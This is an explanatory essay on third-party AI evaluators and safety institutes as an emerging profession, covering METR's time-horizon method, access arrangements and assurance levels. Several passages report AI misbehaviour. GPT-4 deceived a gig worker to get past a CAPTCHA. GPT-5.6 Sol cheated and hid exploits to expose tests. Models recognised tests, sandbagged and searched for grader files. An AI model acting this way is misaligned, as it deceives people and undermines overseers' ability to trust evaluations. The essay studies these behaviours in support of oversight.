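# Third-party AI evaluators and safety institute staff as an emerging profession

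## Who evaluates advanced AI, and what would make them a profession

Third-party AI evaluators are people and organisations that test advanced AI systems that others have built, or review how the builders handle risk, and report a judgement. Most of their work concerns frontier developers, the few companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build the most capable general-purpose models. An evaluator might test whether a new model can talk a novice through growing a virus, or whether it behaves better when there are signs that it is being tested. Some evaluators work at nonprofits and small firms, and others at safety institutes, the usual name for government bodies whose technical staff test advanced AI.

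At the start of 2023, hardly anyone evaluated advanced AI full time. By the end of 2026, the evaluators had their own forum, two of their leaders had testified to the US Senate, and at least one frontier developer was giving outsiders nearly the same access as its employees. Whether that makes their work a profession like accounting or surveying depends largely on how one defines the word.

### The main employers

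METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known product is a chart showing how long the software tasks that agents can finish would take a human expert. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, reported that METR had 30 staff in April 2026, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions new hires in research, operations and policy between March and June. METR runs mostly on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies, but they let it use their models for free.

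Apollo Research, which has offices in London and San Francisco, focuses on scheming. *About Apollo* defines this as advanced AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned objectives (goals their developers did not intend). Until January 2026, Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that holds the money and legal responsibility for a project. It then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because demand was growing and it doubted that a nonprofit could meet that demand at scale. To protect its mission, it reserved certain board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

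Apollo now also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents. Evaluation is no longer its researchers' main work. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks it second, behind a "science of scheming" that tries to predict how future models will turn out, on the grounds that tests of today's models cannot show this.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) differs from the other organizations in that it does little evaluating. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI before founding AVERI with others in 2025, describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a charitable think tank that wants to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". By auditing he means verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and measuring its systems and practices against standards, with secure access to non-public information. Kahn (2026), in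 *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had no interest in conducting audits itself, but Brundage's account allows for a few pilots. AVERI had seven staff when it launched in January 2026; the figure of 14 in Kahn's article is the number it hoped to fund.

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that started in October 2024, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography of its chief executive, a Berkeley statistics professor. The lab builds open tools for understanding and steering AI systems, for instance by showing which internal components of a model drive a given answer. Built In's *Transluce*, a company directory page, lists 20 employees but gives no date for the count. Evaluation is only part of the work at Transluce, too. According to its fundraising page, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, 60%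 of new donations would go to expanding the lab's existing research and 15% to evaluating model releases and pressing risks.

SecureBio is a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions and, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, is meant to measure how well a model can help someone doing viral research troubleshoot practical problems. SecureBio now has government customers. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it, as part of a consortium, to develop biological threat evaluations over three years, following an earlier award to SecureBio from the US government.

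That US award came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both test models from the leading companies, and both can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that is unavailable to a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their legal powers are more limited than one might expect of government bodies.

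### From ARC Evals to the autumn of 2026

METR began as ARC Evals, a team that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up as a side project to run experiments on real models. ARC is a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. In early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team access to GPT-4 and Claude. The team tested whether either model was capable of autonomous replication, meaning copying itself to new servers, obtaining more computing power and keeping itself running without human help. Neither was. In the best-known trial, GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit gig worker that it had impaired vision, and the worker solved a CAPTCHA for it.

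This was a rough test of danger, but it gave the companies a precedent for giving outsiders access. METR later claimed credit, on a recruitment page, for making tests of autonomous replication something everybody takes for granted, and cited AI companies' 2023 promise to the White House to look for the ability. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and took the name METR that December.

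Governments were setting up their own evaluation bodies in the same period. In spring 2023 the British government created a taskforce on advanced AI, which soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce and recruited machine-learning researchers into the civil service. Apollo, then a few months old, sent it policy recommendations. In November the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute at the summit. Within about a year, the British institute had tested four large language models, run several tests on models before their release and agreed to test jointly with the Americans, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from the names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February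 2025, and the US institute became CAISI that June.

The nonprofits' work then changed in kind as well as in volume. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one model evaluation report in 2023, three in 2024, nine in 2025 and only two in 2026 up to September. But between January and early November 2026, METR also published four reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, two exercises in which staff tried to defeat a company's internal monitoring of its agents, and a Frontier Risk Report that drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had moved from examining products towards examining companies. AVERI argues for the same move, and *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses its case for auditing the organisations that build AI rather than single models.

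Money and political attention followed. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a large sum for an organisation that had 30 staff in the spring. In September the AI Evaluator Forum, a body that AVERI helped to found, published an open letter in which more than 100 signatories asked every frontier developer to embed outside evaluators inside the company. At the end of that month Apollo and METR both published accounts of their testimony to the Senate. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic linked the step to a White House accord in which companies had pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

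### First, second and third parties

Auditors in older industries classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the organization being assessed. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own products or practices. In a second-party assessment, an outside provider examines them under a contract with the company. In a third-party assessment, the reviewer has no contractual relationship with the company, and in some fields a government appoints the reviewer.

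Read literally, the last definition would count very few evaluators of frontier models as third parties, because anyone who wants to test a model before release has to agree terms with the developer, if only on confidentiality. Of the 15 reports on METR's list, 12 came from partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download, so METR needed no permission. Yet it would be odd to call METR a contractor in the 12 partnerships, since it took no payment for them. Groves and colleagues concede that the line between second and third party is often unclear in practice, and that people use "independent audit" for both.

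A better test for this field is whether the evaluator belongs to the developer or relies on it for pay or future work. The field's own documents lean toward this test. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators will have agreements with developers but limits those agreements. A frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and payment may not depend on the evaluator's findings. Under Anthropic's similar criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

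These conditions are looser than they look. The letter rules out only payment that depends on findings, so an evaluator that hopes to be paid again next year still has a reason to be agreeable. Some of the field's best-known organizations also have business ties that raise doubts about whether the conditions are met. Apollo evaluates frontier models and is courting companies at the frontier of agent development for its monitoring product, and these may be the same companies whose models it evaluates. Accenture, which Anthropic lists among its evaluators, is a consulting firm that announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. The Frontier Model Forum, which supported SecureBio's virology test, is an association founded by frontier developers. None of this proves that anyone has skewed a result, but claims to be "third-party" need to be checked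 case by case, because an evaluator can be independent of one developer and not of another.

### Neither company staff nor academics

Every frontier developer has safety staff who run many of the same tests as outside evaluators, often with more computing power. Unlike outside evaluators, they draw a salary from, and usually hold shares in, a business that profits when the model ships. Many of them are as worried about AI as anyone at METR, and they can fix problems or argue in the meeting where the launch is decided, which outsiders can't do. But the public can't tell a conscientious internal team from a compliant one. An outside evaluator is valuable mainly because people outside the company believe it, and it loses that credibility if it quietly lets a bad model through. Independence also means that someone without a stake in the result chooses which risks to test, which UK AISI counts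 among its benefits.

The company team has much better access than outside evaluators. Its members can watch a model change during training, read the logs of how colleagues use it and see what the monitoring systems catch. Outsiders have mostly received the "final checkpoint", the finished version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst possibilities, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do harm in that period, for example by tampering with its successor. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument about timing holds regardless, since a test at release cannot detect what happened months earlier. Anthropic concedes as much when it describes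 its aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the developer understand about the developer's systems.

The two groups also write for different readers. Internal results go to managers, and the public sees what the company chooses to put in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. An evaluator typically writes a report under its own name, though the developer may have a say in what it contains. Increasingly, these reports give a second opinion on the company's own risk assessment, work that is closer to financial auditing than to laboratory testing.

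Academics are also independent of the company and use much of the same method as evaluators, but their incentives differ. University researchers get credit for publishing new ideas, and running a known test properly on another model won't earn them tenure. They mostly study models that are already on sale or free to download, at a pace that suits the research, while evaluators work to the developer's release date. In its first year, UK AISI wrote that it planned on one to two weeks for its standard tier of tests, and it named rigour under tight deadlines as a key difficulty.

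These categories overlap. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, used to do safety research at OpenAI, and Steinhardt runs Transluce while holding a university post. METR has also run a randomised controlled trial of AI coding tools, which economists would recognise as research. Evaluators are therefore easier to identify by the job than by who does it. An evaluator judges a particular system or company, on a deadline, for readers who cannot check the judgement themselves.

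### Two yardsticks

A group of experts can matter in public life in at least two ways. Political scientists have a theory of how such a group persuades governments to see a problem as it does, and sociologists have a theory of how it gains control of a kind of work.

The political scientist Peter Haas set out the first in 1992, in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, his introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He wanted to explain why states sometimes agree on highly technical matters even when their interests make deadlock seem likely. Part of his answer was that officials facing uncertainty turn to networks of experts, and that the experts in some of these networks give the same advice. He called such a network an epistemic community and listed four features that define it. His study of the ozone layer, in the same issue, illustrates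 each one.

1. Members share principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act. The atmospheric scientists and officials in the ozone case thought it wrong to leave people and ecosystems exposed to more ultraviolet light.
2. They share causal beliefs about where the problem comes from, and therefore about which policies would help. In this case, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from refrigerators and spray cans destroy ozone.
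3. They share notions of validity, meaning internal standards for what counts as good evidence, such as which measurements and atmospheric models to trust.
4. They share a policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain. Here it was the effort to control CFCs by treaty.

An epistemic community must have all four features. Haas distinguishes such communities from interest groups, whose members share values but no common account of causes, and from professions, whose members share a body of knowledge but not necessarily values or aims. In his example, economists as a whole are a profession, while a school such as the Keynesians may be an epistemic community. He adds that a community's influence lasts when its members take up posts inside government. Safety institutes therefore matter to evaluators both because they test AI systems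 and because they offer evaluators such posts.

The second yardstick has more than one version. Harold Wilensky, an American sociologist, proposed in 1964 that occupations become professions in a rough sequence, in which people begin to do the work full time, then training schools, an association, state licensing and a code of ethics follow. *Going pro?* is in the same tradition and defines professionalisation by training, certification, codes of conduct and membership bodies. Such checklists are useful, but they explain little about why some occupations that meet every criterion stay weak, or why others lose work they once controlled.

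Andrew Abbott took up that question in *The System of Professions* (1988). He defined professions loosely, as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases", and shifted attention from their institutions to their work. His central idea is jurisdiction, the link between an occupation and the tasks it claims as its own. Jurisdictions are exclusive, so when one group gains one, another usually loses it, and the history of any profession is largely one of disputes with neighbouring occupations. In one of Abbott's long examples, American psychiatrists came to treat everyday personal troubles that people had earlier taken to the clergy.

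Occupations press these claims in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and can win in one while losing in another. They compete using abstract knowledge. A group with a general theory of its problem can redefine the problem, take on new tasks and explain why its rivals' approach is wrong, while a group that knows only a few techniques can lose its work to anyone who learns them, or to a machine.

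Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis (classifying a problem), inference (reasoning about it) and treatment (acting on it). Evaluators diagnose and infer, while developers handle treatment, which here means retraining a model, adding safeguards or holding back a release. This arrangement fits Abbott's theory, in which full control is only one of the possible settlements between occupations. An occupation may also be subordinate to another, as nurses were to physicians, divide the work with a rival, or hold only an advisory right to comment on what another group does. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports look most like this advisory role.

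The ozone scientists pass Haas's test but not Abbott's. They agreed on values, causes, evidence and a remedy, and helped bring about a treaty. But they came from several occupations, needed no licence, and never gained or sought an exclusive right to any kind of work. Company auditors are the reverse. In many countries only they may legally sign off a large company's accounts, and they defend this privilege fiercely, but they share no policy goal and would see no need for one.

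AI evaluators could likewise win the policy argument but lose jurisdiction over the work. Suppose they all agree that advanced AI might escape human control, agree on which tests reveal that risk, and persuade legislators to make outside audits compulsory. Haas would count that as a success. But if the law requires "qualified auditors", large accounting and consulting firms could take most of the work, because they already have the staff, insurance and clients. Brundage told Kahn that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could move into the business.

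## What evaluators do and what expertise it takes

How easily an accounting firm could move into AI evaluation depends on how hard the work is to learn. Much of it is machine-learning engineering and statistics, which many people can do. The harder parts are deciding what to measure at the start and what the result implies about risk at the end. METR's time horizon, the quantity behind its well-known chart, is a good example of the whole process because METR has published the method in detail and outsiders have criticized it closely.

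### From a risk to a set of tasks

Evaluators start by identifying a way an AI system could cause harm, a step UK AISI calls risk modelling. Its staff map the route from an ability, such as writing code, to an outcome, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and look for points along the route that they can test. The design of the test depends on the details of the route. If evaluators are worried about inexperienced attackers, they should use prompts that an inexperienced person would write, and the institute suggested copying these from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. Testing the harm itself is often too dangerous, so evaluators use a substitute and ask specialists whether it is close enough to the real thing.

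METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete because an agent that escaped human control or took over AI research would have to do long, complicated work by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a professional a few seconds. In a 56-minute task, the agent has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for simulating trades run 30 times faster. A later version of the suite has 228 tasks.

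Every task needs complete instructions and a result that a computer can check, because nobody could mark a thousand attempts by hand for every new model. This makes the tasks tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. They found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The domain of a task matters even more. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

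### Timing people

METR measures the length of each task by paying professionals to do it and timing them. For its 2025 paper, METR used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by people with about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person can't distort much.

The measured length of a task depends on who is timed doing it. When METR timed people on jobs from its own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" is therefore two hours of work for a newcomer, and someone who knows the project might finish it in under half an hour.

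For some tasks, METR has no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's figure instead. In their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29%. Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who gave up would mostly have been slow. In the post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting for these failures raises models' time horizons by 28–47% but barely changes how fast they double.

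### Drawing out the model's full ability

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a task, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to it. A bad scaffold can make a capable model look weak. Evaluators worried about danger want to know roughly the most a model can do, and they call the effort to find this out "elicitation".

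METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff try out scaffolds on a small "dev set" of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then switch to a larger "test set", because scores on the tasks used for tuning would be too high. UK AISI splits its tasks the same way, and may also train the model further on the subject of the test or break the safeguards that stop the model from answering. Even so, the institute wrote in its first year that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out the full extent of a model's abilities.

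METR runs the model six times on each task, for a total of about a thousand runs. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The runs alone would in theory take a day, but the infrastructure breaks and some of the tasks turn out to be faulty.

### The 50% time horizon

METR counts each run as a success or a failure. Where a task produces a score rather than a plain pass, the threshold is roughly what a skilled human achieves. METR then fits a logistic curve, in which the probability of success falls with the logarithm of the time that a task takes people:

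$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. The fit estimates $h$ and $\beta$ from the agent's results. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by the slope $\beta$.

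Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. The log-odds of an 80% success rate are $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. For the agent to succeed 80% of the time, a task must therefore be 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.31 doublings shorter than 120 minutes, which is $120/2^{2.31}$, or about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. On an eight-hour task, the agent in this example has a 23% chance of success.

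The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work unattended, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

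The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. This trend is more reliable than any one model's figure, because a suite that is too easy or too hard shifts every model's figure in the same direction. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth but dispute how METR's curve converts human time into difficulty. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer for people. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

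### Reading the transcripts

A scoring program checks only what the agent submits, so somebody has to look at how the agent produced it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for signs of cheating in the transcripts. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

The rule evaluators use to score cheating can matter more than the statistics. Suppose a model passes 7 runs out of 10, and reviewers find that it cheated in 3 of the 7. Its success rate is 70% if every pass counts and 40% if cheating counts as failure. METR normally uses the second rule, which is sensible for measuring how much work the model can do honestly. But the model might also have succeeded without cheating in those 3 runs, so 40% may understate its ability, which is a more dangerous mistake than overstating it when assessing risk.

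In June 2026 this problem sank a measurement. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR the finished model, a version without guardrails, and access to the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR worked out the 50% horizon in three ways:

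| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The upper end of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have narrowed the estimate. The suite was also running out of hard tasks, and since May METR had warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published the three figures but declined to endorse any of them.

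METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgment may well be right, but it is an expert opinion formed largely without the measurement METR had set out to make.

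Seven months earlier the step had been much easier. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. That range is also wide, but METR could accept it because even the top was well below any worrying level. As models approach a dangerous level, the same imprecision can change the conclusion about risk.

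METR also found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught this through its monitoring and told METR, which suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR added that it might become *more* worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is uncomfortable but sound as far as it goes, and it leaves an evaluator who tests only the finished model with hardly any possible result that is clearly good news.

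### When a model recognises a test

All testing assumes that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour afterwards. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that this assumption may fail for a system that pursues objectives competently, because it can take the test itself into account. Apollo Research (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell testing from deployment and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely.

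A model that suspects it is being tested may deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. If it solves an eight-hour problem without cheating, evaluators still learn that it can, but a failure may be very weak evidence that it can't. Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave. If a model refrains from sabotage while it suspects a test, evaluators still don't know whether it would do the same when it thinks it is unobserved.

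Some models already recognise when they are being tested. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025) gave awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during a test. Directly removing the awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour rarer. Awareness therefore causes some of the good behaviour in these tests, so a clean result from a model that recognises the test is probably too favourable, by an amount that nobody can yet state.

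The main defence is to read the model's reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI go through the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. This method fails if the reasoning doesn't show what the model is trying to do. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a finished model that is scheming can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to act and people can't follow its reasoning. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* also warns that competition may push developers towards designs that abandon readable reasoning.

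### Reviewing the developer's evidence

Evaluators cannot learn some of what they most need to know, such as how the company trained the model, from test scores. The alternative is to examine the developer's own evidence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis" and thinks it odd that people so often lump them together. He expects that once the risks are serious, companies will produce most of the facts that matter and outsiders will mainly judge what those facts imply. He suspects that the two jobs need quite different skills and doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both. METR did both in its Frontier Risk Report of early 2026.

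METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is almost entirely the second kind. Anthropic had argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic went through nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of future models. It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

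A small METR team received the unredacted draft in August 2025, along with a critique by an internal Anthropic team and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought. A model penalised this way may learn to stop writing such thoughts down while still acting on them, which would make its reasoning much less informative to an evaluator.

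Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who only ran tests on Opus 4 could hardly have discovered this.

Other checks were less thorough. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. It also could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

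METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasons. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason in misaligned ways "instinctively", without writing the reasoning out where anyone could read it. For the same reason, it thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not spoiled the alignment tests. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The remaining objections didn't change the verdict, largely because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage, an argument that gets weaker with each new model.

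### Which of these skills belong to evaluators

The statistical skills evaluators need are not unique to their profession. METR's time-horizon method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's public data to produce estimates that predicted held-out results better than METR's own method did.

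Engineering skill does not set outside evaluators apart, because company teams have it too. R&D World reported that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6 also acknowledged cheating and fabricated research results, so METR had not found something the company missed. In its assurance checklist, METR asks the developer to confirm that METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company, an acknowledgement that the developer has the advantage. Knowledge of viruses or cyberattacks belongs to virologists and security specialists. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessors may be especially helpful in specialised or classified fields, where developers may lack the data or expertise.

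Apollo makes the best case that evaluators have a speciality of their own. It argues that testing AI models for scheming takes expertise that product development does not, and that developers gain little commercially from building that expertise. An outside group can bring the specialists together and spread their work over several companies. This economic argument is plausible, even allowing for Apollo's commercial interest.

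The other candidate is the questioning in METR's 2025 review. A financial auditor would recognise the method of finding the assumption behind a conclusion, asking about it, and checking the answer with someone who hasn't been briefed. But few auditors would know to ask about a penalty on a model's reasoning, and few machine-learning researchers have practice cross-examining a company. Evaluators need both kinds of expertise, an uncommon combination, though an accounting firm with enough money could assemble a team that has it.

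Designing good tests also seems hard to delegate, even to a machine. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed how well public models do work relevant to AI research. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including the design of new AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. They were judging attempts at their own job, and many such findings have become outdated within a year as models improved, but for now the staff still do the design work.

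Evaluators fall furthest short of Abbott's standard of abstract knowledge in the last step, judging risk from a result, because they have no accepted theory of how many hours of time horizon make a model dangerous. UK AISI wrote in its first year that it wanted to fix in advance which results would cross a threshold, and that the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe. The judgement still depends heavily on the evaluators' experience, as METR's verdict on Sol shows. Evaluators gain that experience by working with unreleased models and confidential documents, and developers decide who has access to them.

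## How evaluators get access to companies and their models

Only a few new laws require developers to show outsiders their unreleased models or records. Evaluators otherwise get access by agreement, mostly on the developer's terms, and those terms limit what they can conclude.

### What each kind of access can show

Anyone can test a released model through its app or its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that most third-party assessments still rely on publicly available products and information. This access is enough to find out what customers can get a product to do, but it is a poor way to learn what the model is capable of. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the evaluator can't tell whether it is unable to answer or a safeguard stopped it. The findings also come too late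 to affect the release, and they may be out of date within weeks because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

When evaluators get access before release, the developer can still add safeguards or delay the release in response to their findings. Developers sometimes also supply versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving specialists in cybersecurity and biosafety models both with and without safety mitigations, so that they could test the underlying ability. According to OpenAI's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates. Testing only an early checkpoint could understate what the finished model can do.

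Access to a model's raw chain of thought helps an evaluator work out why the model failed or behaved well. OpenAI gave several outside groups this access for GPT-5, on the grounds that some sandbagging or scheming might be visible only there.

Model internals are the numbers a network computes with, namely its weights, which are set during training, and its activations, which change with every input. With access to these, an evaluator can look for signs of deception that don't appear in the model's written output, or retrain the model to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. But evaluators also need the infrastructure to do this work. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model itself to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It asked outside assessors to review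 the method and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

Evaluators need access to a company's records and staff to judge the company rather than a model. Records can show how employees use a model internally, what the monitoring has caught and what the training rewarded. The four participating companies gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing. Talking to staff adds information that nobody thought to write down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that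 employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

One kind of access doesn't automatically include the others. Anyone who downloads a DeepSeek model gets its weights and can read its raw reasoning, but doesn't learn how DeepSeek's staff monitor it.

### How much to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce, created a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on the link between access and confidence. The scale describes how much of an auditor's conclusion depends on believing the company.

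Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result. Brundage and colleagues think neither of these levels is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

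The top of the scale is so far away because even an auditor who received every document they requested would still need a way to know that the documents were genuine and that none was missing. METR had a small version of this problem in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, when it could not verify the company's estimates of computing power. Auditors with employee-like access can browse internal systems and so depend less on what the company chooses to hand over, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

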